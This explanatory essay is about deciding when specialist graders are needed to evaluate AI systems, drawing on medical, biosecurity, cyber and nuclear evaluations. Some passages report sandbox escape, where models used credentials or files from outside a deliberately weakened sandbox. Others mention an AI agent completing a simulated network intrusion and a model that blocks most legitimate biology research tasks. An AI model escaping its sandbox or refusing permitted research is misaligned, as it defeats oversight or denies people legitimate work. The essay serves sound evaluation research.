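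Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not originally planned this analysis, and the interval includes both a modest hindrance and more than a doubling. Participants with the models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

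This is fairly good evidence against the largest fears about novices using these particular models, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect a safety trial should be able to detect, and the interval lies well below that.

Models like these had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests overstate the models' usefulness because experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Over the weeks, participants with access to the models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

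Another possible explanation is that the participants used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with the models never uploaded an image for analysis. A more practised group might have done better. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and better models have appeared since. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design, and they registered their main analysis before learning which participants were in which group.

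### Surrounding systems and opponents

Some failures occur even without a user. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written code for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Developers usually test such code by running one small piece on made-up inputs to check its output and speed. One piece ran much faster than the original code in this test but made the full model slower when the researchers installed it.

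The cause was where the data was stored. In the isolated test, the processor had to fetch each input from slow memory, which the new code did quickly. Inside the model, the preceding step had just left the data in fast memory, so there was little fetching to speed up.

In a more dangerous fault they describe, a piece of code reads slightly past the end of its data. When the code is tested on its own, the neighbouring memory is often readable, so the code returns the right answer and passes. In the full model, that memory may be inaccessible, and the program crashes. A programmer who marked the output of the isolated test as correct would have graded it accurately.

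Zeng and colleagues present these as illustrative cases, so they show that such faults happen but not how often. Their remedy is to install each piece of code in the complete model and keep it only if the model still works and runs faster. All ten models they tried ran faster than their unoptimised versions. A test under the conditions of use can therefore be quick and fully automatic when those conditions consist of other software. The company running the model already has the real system and can rerun it at will, whereas evaluators rarely have that kind of access to patients.

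Security tests are harder to make realistic because real networks have people defending them. The AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, an AI agent completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May the figure was 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65% in April and from 26% to 88% in May. The institute cautions that the simulation has no active defenders to notice the intruder and shut it out.

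Defenders could greatly reduce the success rate of an attack with so many steps. Suppose they have an independent 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed is 0.95³² ≈ 19%, so an agent that succeeds in 60% of attempts on the undefended network would succeed in about 12%. If the chance of detection were 1% a step, it would still succeed in about 43%. An experienced defender could suggest which detection rate is closer for a given company, but measuring the rate would take an exercise against a defended network. The simulated result still supports a presence claim. An attacker with a 12% chance of success against each company could try twenty companies and expect to get into two or three.

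### A clinic in Nairobi

The grading study by Feng and colleagues used realistic inputs, questions that physicians had typed at work, but did not measure what happened to patients. Researchers in Kenya have tracked patient outcomes for a system used in clinics. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship and see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds nothing wrong, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one that the clinician must read before continuing.

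Much of the work of making the clinic's AI decision-support tool useful had little to do with the quality of its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clinic's quality team found no harmful advice in 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version, and gave 85 of them one of the two highest ratings. But clinicians had to press a button to get the advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and in many cases did not act on correct advice.

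Penda then made the tool run automatically, which created other problems that a panel grading only the advice would have missed. If advice appeared when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change course. Clinicians started to ignore red alerts when there were too many. Speed mattered so much that Penda preferred a quick model to slower ones that might have reasoned better about difficult cases.

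Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Grading by GPT-4.1 showed larger reductions, of 19% and 22%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

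*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomised trial by a team that included three of the same Penda researchers. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Of the clinical officers who treated them, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged that the clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

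The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that had not resolved. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval was from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool harmed patients and conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

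The physicians saw an improvement that did not appear in the patients' results. One plausible explanation is that better decisions may help patients in ways that seldom show within the 14-day follow-up, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. One clinician told WEMU that an alert led her to listen to the heart of a baby with an apparent cold, and that a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The follow-up might have been too short to capture a benefit like that.

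Alternatively, the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. It pointed out gaps in what clinicians wrote, and the physicians then judged the care from those same notes. Raman and colleagues describe a similar result from a study by Abaluck and colleagues, in which health workers thought more highly of notes written with a model's help but became no better at deciding which patients needed tests. The Kenyan trial can't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

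### What specialists add to a trial

Specialists made the conditions realistic in all of the trials with people. Doctors wrote the scenarios for Bean and colleagues, and clinicians at Penda decided that missing vital signs should trigger a red alert but that some gaps in a patient's history should not. Raman and colleagues point out that even a statistical comparison between test conversations and real ones requires domain knowledge, because someone has to choose which features to compare. A statistician might compare the length of messages when the important difference is whether patients mention their medicines.

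Running these tests safely also depends on specialists. Penda's quality team reviewed those 100 cases before expanding the tool, and a reviewer without medical training could have overlooked a harmful recommendation. For their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues consulted experts in virology, biosecurity and national security, who assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it.

Specialists may have to judge the outcomes as well. A program can count deaths, but when a patient in a trial becomes seriously ill, someone must decide whether the tool's advice contributed, which is easier for a doctor who can read the whole record. By contrast, instruments with preset thresholds did much of the final measurement in the laboratory trial. Specialists had to set those thresholds, but they did not have to judge each participant's work.

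However, a panel's predictions cannot replace the test. Before the laboratory trial, experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with the models would finish, or about nine and 21 people. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group finished. Chance could explain the error for the internet group, but not for the model group. The forecasters had overestimated both how easy the tasks were and how much the models would help. Hong and colleagues' planning assumptions, which drew on expert consultation and pilot tests, were even further off, at 18.8% and 40.4%.

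The errors went in both directions. Participants found one task much easier than the planners expected, even though it relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have to pick the step most likely to stop a novice. A panel that had picked this task would have been wrongly reassured by a model's inability to help with it.

### The case for field evidence alone

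If experts' forecasts, exam scores and simulated patients can all be this far off, it is reasonable to question certifying a system based on them. A hospital wants to know whether its patients will do better with the system. On this view, a panel's opinion is at best a prediction of that, and the hospital should wait for the actual results.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) come close to this position in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*. They examined 28 deployments in fields including education, healthcare, software and law, and argue that evaluators should measure how a system changes what people can achieve instead of the quality of its outputs. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in its developer's validation, but outside researchers who studied it in use found that it missed 67% of cases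 while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

Mondal and Bhardwaj also want evaluators to follow people over time and test them without the system, because someone who does better with an assistant may be losing the skill to work alone. At Penda, however, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. A test of the model's outputs could not have detected whether clinicians gained or lost skill.

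The 28 cases were chosen to illustrate failure, so they can't show how often good test results mislead. The sepsis tool is also a conventional prediction program, not a language model. But the argument doesn't depend on a failure rate. When a certificate makes a claim about patients, evidence about patients is more direct than evidence about answers. In the Oxford trial, the evidence about answers suggested a benefit that users did not get.

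The main difficulty is that new models can appear before a trial is finished or published. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored the randomised trial in Kenya, announced the trial's launch in March 2025. The researchers finished enrolling patients in July and published their results on GPT-4o in June 2026. That same month, Feng and colleagues collected questions for a comparison that included GPT-5.5. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, shortly before the trial ended on 22 August.

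Rare outcomes make trials slower still. Bilal Mateen, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people. A standard approximation shows why. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, this comes to about 73,000 in each group, or 146,000 in total, before allowing for the fact that each clinician treats many patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 people in 12 weeks. At that pace, enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years, and Penda would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

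It would be unethical to ask novices to make a real weapon with a model's help, so researchers use safe stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that results on these tasks may not carry over to the dangerous ones. Field evidence about misuse is therefore also a proxy, and specialists have to judge how closely it matches the real task. In medicine, an ethics committee needs reason to believe a chatbot's advice is safe before it lets the chatbot advise patients in a trial, and that has to come from earlier tests and from people who can assess them. Waiting for evidence from ordinary use, as happened with the sepsis tool, exposes patients to the fault before anyone discovers it.

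Vaccaro and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers use past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to how much a model helps people. They would then estimate each new model's effect from its scores and run a fresh trial only as a spot check or when the estimate looked worrying. This would save a lot of time if the relationship were stable. In the Oxford results, however, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Scores from longer conversations, or from tests of whether a model asks for missing facts, might predict better, but finding out would take several more trials.

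Trial results also may not carry over to other settings. Penda had a strong quality programme and years of experience with simpler reminder systems, and it adapted AI Consult to Kenyan guidelines and local diseases. A hospital in Birmingham that bought the same software could not assume the same results, because its doctors would have different training, its patients would have different illnesses, and its managers might not spend months adjusting the alerts. Judging which of these differences matter requires people who know both places, even though the original result came from thousands of patients rather than a panel.

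## Deciding when a specialist is required

Few teams can afford specialists at every stage of an evaluation, let alone a trial for every new model. They have to decide how much specialist work each claim needs. Six questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Is the claim that a capability is present, or that a system performs at a stated rate? A presence claim may leave a specialist only one output to judge, whereas claims about performance or absence take far more work.
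2. Can a program check success with a test that captures what matters in use? If it can, nobody needs specialist training to grade the outputs, though a specialist may have to design the tasks.
3. When generalists and specialists grade the same outputs in a pilot, how often do the specialists overturn the generalists' grades, and in which direction? If they seldom do, auditing a sample is usually enough.
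4. Which costs more, a false pass or a false fail? A team can put up with many errors of the cheap kind but few of the expensive kind.
5. Is the knowledge needed for grading unwritten, secret or legally restricted? If so, specialists can't hand it to generalists in a rubric and have to grade the outputs themselves.
6. Does success depend on conditions of use that only practitioners know? If so, even perfect grades are not enough, and the system needs a trial.

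A team can answer the first two questions at a desk, and the answers may spare it the pilot. The six answers together point to one of five levels of specialist involvement:

| Level | What specialists do | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No specialist | Nothing | A program can check success, and sound tasks already exist |
| Specialist design | Choose the tasks and check the answer key | A program can check success, but only a practitioner knows which tasks matter |
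| Specialist audit | Regrade a random sample | Specialists overturn few grades, or the errors are cheap |
| Specialist panel | Grade every output and sign the conclusion | Specialists overturn many grades, errors are expensive, or a rubric can't convey the knowledge |
| Specialist-supervised trial | Set realistic conditions, watch for harm and judge outcomes | Success depends on what happens after the system gives its output |

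Each level normally includes the specialist work in the rows above it. A team can start at the top and move down only when an answer gives it a reason to.

### What to look for in a pilot

Suppose generalists grade 100 outputs, passing 60 and failing 40. Specialists then regrade all 100 without seeing the first grades, and overturn nine of the passes and one of the fails. The overall overturn rate is 10%, but it is 15% for passes and only 2.5% for fails. A team that looked only at the overall rate would miss that these generalists are much too lenient.

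The earlier audit examples suggest rough boundaries. When specialists overturned 5% of the generalists' grades, using generalists saved well over half of the specialists' work. When they overturned 24%, it saved about a quarter. An audit therefore makes sense at 5% or below, and at 25% the specialists might as well grade everything. Between those figures, the choice depends on how serious the errors would be.

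The pilot needs at least two specialists, because specialists also disagree with each other. In the nutrition experiment described earlier, replacing GPT-4 with another dietitian would have reduced disagreement only from 36% to 25%.

A small pilot won't reveal rare errors, so if a rare error could kill someone, the team should plant examples of it among the outputs.

### Why the costly error changes sides

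Whether a false pass or a false fail does more harm depends on what people do with the result. A false pass is worse for a chatbot that advises patients, because a clinic will rely on a chatbot that passes. When the test measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a false fail is worse, because a company puts fewer safeguards on a model that fails.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes a test in which the model has to design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. An automatic grader applies five criteria. It may reject some approaches that would work and accept some designs that would not produce a working virus.

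Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. A safety team has to worry that some of the nine failures may be valid designs that the grader did not recognise, whereas a buyer evaluating a useful skill would worry that the one success was not real. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because it increasingly doubts that the results show whether the designs are biologically viable.

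Specialists with limited time should therefore regrade the passes when the skill is useful and the fails when it is dangerous. The lenient generalists in the pilot tend to overstate what the model can do, so they would be risky judges of medical advice but fairly safe judges of a dangerous capability. Even for a dangerous capability, specialists should check more of the fails, because one error in 40 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 13%.

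Overstating a danger also does harm. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to another model, although Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with the previous version. Many of the blocked requests presumably come from legitimate researchers.

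### What a panel is worth

Suppose a wrong certificate would cost a hospital $2 million. Without specialists, the certificate has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a specialist panel would cut this to 5%. The expected loss falls from 0.20 × $2 million = $400,000 to 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000, so the panel is worth up to $300,000.

If three specialists each grade 200 outputs and spend half an hour on each, they work 300 hours. At $200 an hour, this costs $60,000 and leaves the hospital $240,000 better off on average. The panel would pay for itself even if it cut the chance of a wrong certificate by only three percentage points.

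The hospital should also ask whether it needs all three specialists. One would cost $20,000. If that one cut the chance of error to 10%, the other two would cost another $40,000 and save another $100,000, so they would be worth hiring.

If a wrong certificate cost only $500,000, the hospital should hire one specialist rather than the full panel of three. The first specialist would cost $20,000 and save $50,000, while the other two would cost $40,000 and save another $25,000. The full panel would still save more than it cost, $75,000 against $60,000, so a team that compares it only with having no specialists will sometimes hire too many.

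Delay can cost more than the specialists' fees. The three specialists would each need 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. If each working day of delay cost the hospital $20,000, the delay would cost $250,000, slightly more than the panel's whole benefit. Six specialists could split the work, with three still grading each output, which would halve the delay without increasing the fees.

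The weakest inputs are the 20% and the 5%. A pilot measures how often individual grades are wrong, but those errors make the certificate wrong only if they push the result across the required level. Suppose the hospital requires 60% good answers and its generalists overestimate every system by ten points. They will still correctly certify a system that achieves 80%, but they will wrongly certify one that achieves 55%. Specialist grades are therefore most useful when the result is close to the required level.

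Whether a specialist panel is worth its cost also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that pays for a panel may bear little of the loss when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice, so if it counts only its own losses, it will hire too few specialists. Nobody has a credible dollar figure for the harm from a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but almost any figure would justify hiring every qualified specialist available. There may be very few of them, and the EU's Code of Practice lets a company proceed without outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones and finds none.

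### Four cases

Suppose a security team wants to know whether an AI agent can break into a certain kind of server. The team hides a flag on one and has the agent try to find it. This is a presence claim, and a program can check it. The team needs no specialist if it uses a task that security experts have already tested, but a security expert has to design the target if the team wants to draw conclusions about the servers that companies run.

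A generalist should still read the agent's logs for signs of cheating. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security.

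Testing whether a model can find unknown software flaws takes more specialist work than testing it on known ones. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already published, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them. Evaluators can check such findings against the published record, but someone who understands the software has to confirm a reported flaw that nobody has seen before.

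For patches to public code libraries, METR's study with maintainers can serve as the pilot. Its figures imply that maintainers would have rejected about six in ten of the patches that passed, or about four in ten after METR's adjustment for the maintainers' strictness. On that evidence alone, maintainers should grade every patch.

A bad patch that passes the tests does little harm if maintainers already review every patch before adding it to the library, because they lose only the time it takes to reject it. An audit is then enough, in which maintainers review a sample of the passing patches and the certificate states the corrected pass rate. A company that wants to add patches without any review no longer has this protection, so it needs a panel of people who know the project, and it should run the patches inside the complete system.

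Advice on fluids for kidney patients needs the highest level because the claim is about performance, no program can check the answers, and a rubric can easily miss a wrong dose. If lay graders had accepted all 30 unsafe answers in the kidney study and made no other mistakes, specialists would have overturned 12% of their grades. That rate falls in the middle range, where the decision depends on the consequences of a mistake, and here a false pass could harm a patient.

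A panel of kidney specialists should therefore grade the answers. A supervised trial should follow, since patients may not mention that they are on dialysis or may misread the reply. The panel's work would be the reason to think the trial is safe. If only nephrologists will use the chatbot, the panel may be enough for a limited launch, because these users can recognise a bad limit. The clinic would still have to watch how they use it, since clinicians in Nairobi often did not act on correct advice.

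Some information about nuclear weapons is classified, so graders without clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is right, and those who can tell may not be allowed to explain. Anthropic has worked around this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of this red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.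 It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations, and announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts, which it generated from examples that the NNSA supplied. It generated more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's results, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process.

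Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. Even with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If one real nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, that rate would produce about 38 false alarms for every harmful conversation caught.

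In real use, the classifier raised false alarms during a period of news about the Middle East, flagging people who were only discussing events. Anthropic recognised these conversations as harmless when it used another system to review several flagged conversations together. The company says the classifier works well in practice and caught Anthropic's own testers when they did not know it was running, but it gives no error rates for real conversations.

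Under the procedure, testing a model's nuclear knowledge requires a panel of specialists with security clearance. Anthropic's announcement describes the tool that came out of the NNSA's tests but not what the testers learned about the models, so the public has evidence about the tool but none about the models' capability. The list of signs is still useful. A few people with clearance wrote down as much as they were allowed to, and staff without clearance can now apply the list every day.

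### How teams decide in practice

Teams often choose graders based on who is available. Szymanski and colleagues observed developers who took over grading from education experts, reasoning that they had worked with the experts long enough to know how the experts would apply the criteria. The developers could have checked this assumption by having both groups grade the same 50 conversations, but Szymanski and colleagues describe no such comparison.

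The same thing had happened earlier in the project. The team paid 18 experts to write replies to a simulated lecturer, which produced more than 130 conversations. That was too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 artificial conversations modelled on them. It did not have time to evaluate these directly. Each compromise was understandable, but together they meant the chatbot reflected much less expert judgement than the number of experts might suggest.

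The technical lead also suggested that a criterion might be unimportant if most scores on it were perfect. This makes sense for comparing two models, one of the team's aims, but it could be a serious mistake for certification. The next model may fail a criterion that every model meets today, and if the criterion has been dropped, the evaluation could miss a failure that harms users. This was one team at one university, so other teams may decide quite differently.

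The AI Security Institute described a more deliberate system with three tiers of testing, as an ideal it was still working towards. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they produce a worrying or surprising result, the institute adds manual work and some expert red-teaming. It reserves full expert red-teaming, which can take several weeks, for large jumps in capability or worrying results from the second tier.

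The tiers save a lot of expert time, but they have a weakness when the capability is dangerous. If experts look only at what an automated test flags, nobody finds the cases it should have flagged but didn't, and those errors are the more serious ones. The institute acknowledges that its cheaper tests may miss things and says that how much they miss is an open question. Having experts review a small random sample of the results the tests didn't flag would help to answer it.

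In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises independent evaluators on automated tests, which are graded by a program or an LLM judge. It does not cover the hardest part of deciding when a specialist is required, which is judging whether a system can do specialised work "at a professional level", because that judgement requires expertise in the field.

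Within that scope, the network sensibly advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, since people who automate are tempted to measure what a machine can score instead of what they care about. It also advises them to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The network defines a rubric as something evaluators develop with domain experts, but it does not require the people who check the scores to be experts. A team could therefore follow the advice while checking an LLM judge only against lay graders.

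Specialists mattered more in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1. The company wanted to know whether the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded group would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.221. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the model could replace such a specialist.

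People who worked with the model found that it rarely produced new ideas and understated practical obstacles until challenged. Some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses, and it made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a leading specialist.

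The experts did not all agree on how much the model helped, which they rated from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). Two chemists considered its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2. When a capability is dangerous, the chemists' two higher ratings deserve more weight than an average would give them, because one expert's failure to get useful help does not cancel out another's success. Three chemists are too few to show whether the third was stricter or had tried something harder.

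Anthropic also ran an exercise to see how much specialist knowledge its users needed. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team also beat one specialist team on every measure.

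This evidence is weak because it comes from only five teams, and all five biologists would count as specialists compared with most AI testers. It also concerns people producing work with a model's help, which is different from grading work. The specialists' remaining advantage was in noticing small technical problems, such as a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned, and graders need that skill.

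Anthropic repeated this kind of exercise for Mythos 5.2, using different problems. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi quotes the company's finding that no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach the threshold, but objects that the company has not made clear what result would have crossed it. Unless the company specifies this, outsiders can't check its conclusion, even when specialists supply excellent evidence.

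### What a certificate should disclose about its evaluators

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and other organisations. Most of the criteria would work equally well in medicine or law. The criteria cover only the quality of reporting, so a company could earn full marks by honestly describing a bad test.

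Several criteria cover the people who wrote the answer key and graded the outputs. A developer should describe the qualifications and employers of whoever wrote the answer key or rubric. If it used a public test unchanged, it only needs to name the test and its designers' institution. For full marks, it must also state whether anyone checked the key and how the team handled ambiguous questions. If people graded the outputs, the report should give their number, qualifications and affiliations, and how the team recruited them. It should also say whether they knew whose work they were grading, how many people graded each item, how closely they agreed, and how they resolved disagreements.

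For an LLM judge, the developer should name the model, describe any changes to it, and include an example of its instructions. The developer should also state whether anyone compared the judge with human experts, who those experts were, and how well the judge agreed with them. A developer that made no comparison can still earn full marks by briefly explaining why. That is reasonable for a reporting standard, but someone deciding whether to trust a certificate should treat a judge that wasn't compared with experts as untested.

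In one piece of sample wording from McCaslin and colleagues, three graders discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes and exclude the question if they still can't agree, which removes 7% of the responses. A panel certifying a dangerous capability should be wary of copying this, since the excluded answers may include the ones that would work. McCaslin and colleagues do ask developers, in another criterion, to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

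The standard would also meet Zvi's objection. Developers should state which scores would be strong evidence that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. They should also report how long the team had to interpret the results before release, because a specialist who gets the data the evening before a launch is in a poor position to object.

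A certificate should also describe how closely each grader's daily work matches the task, because "three doctors" could mean three dermatologists. It should disclose any financial interest in the result. A panel certifying the fluid chatbot might write that three nephrologists who treat dialysis patients each graded 300 answers without knowing which system had written them. It could add that the developer paid them by the hour, that none owned shares in the developer, that their kappa was 0.70, and that one considered four answers unsafe that the other two had passed.

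When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. For a test of nuclear knowledge, the NNSA could confirm how many cleared specialists graded the answers, what fields they work in and how often they agreed, without revealing any questions.
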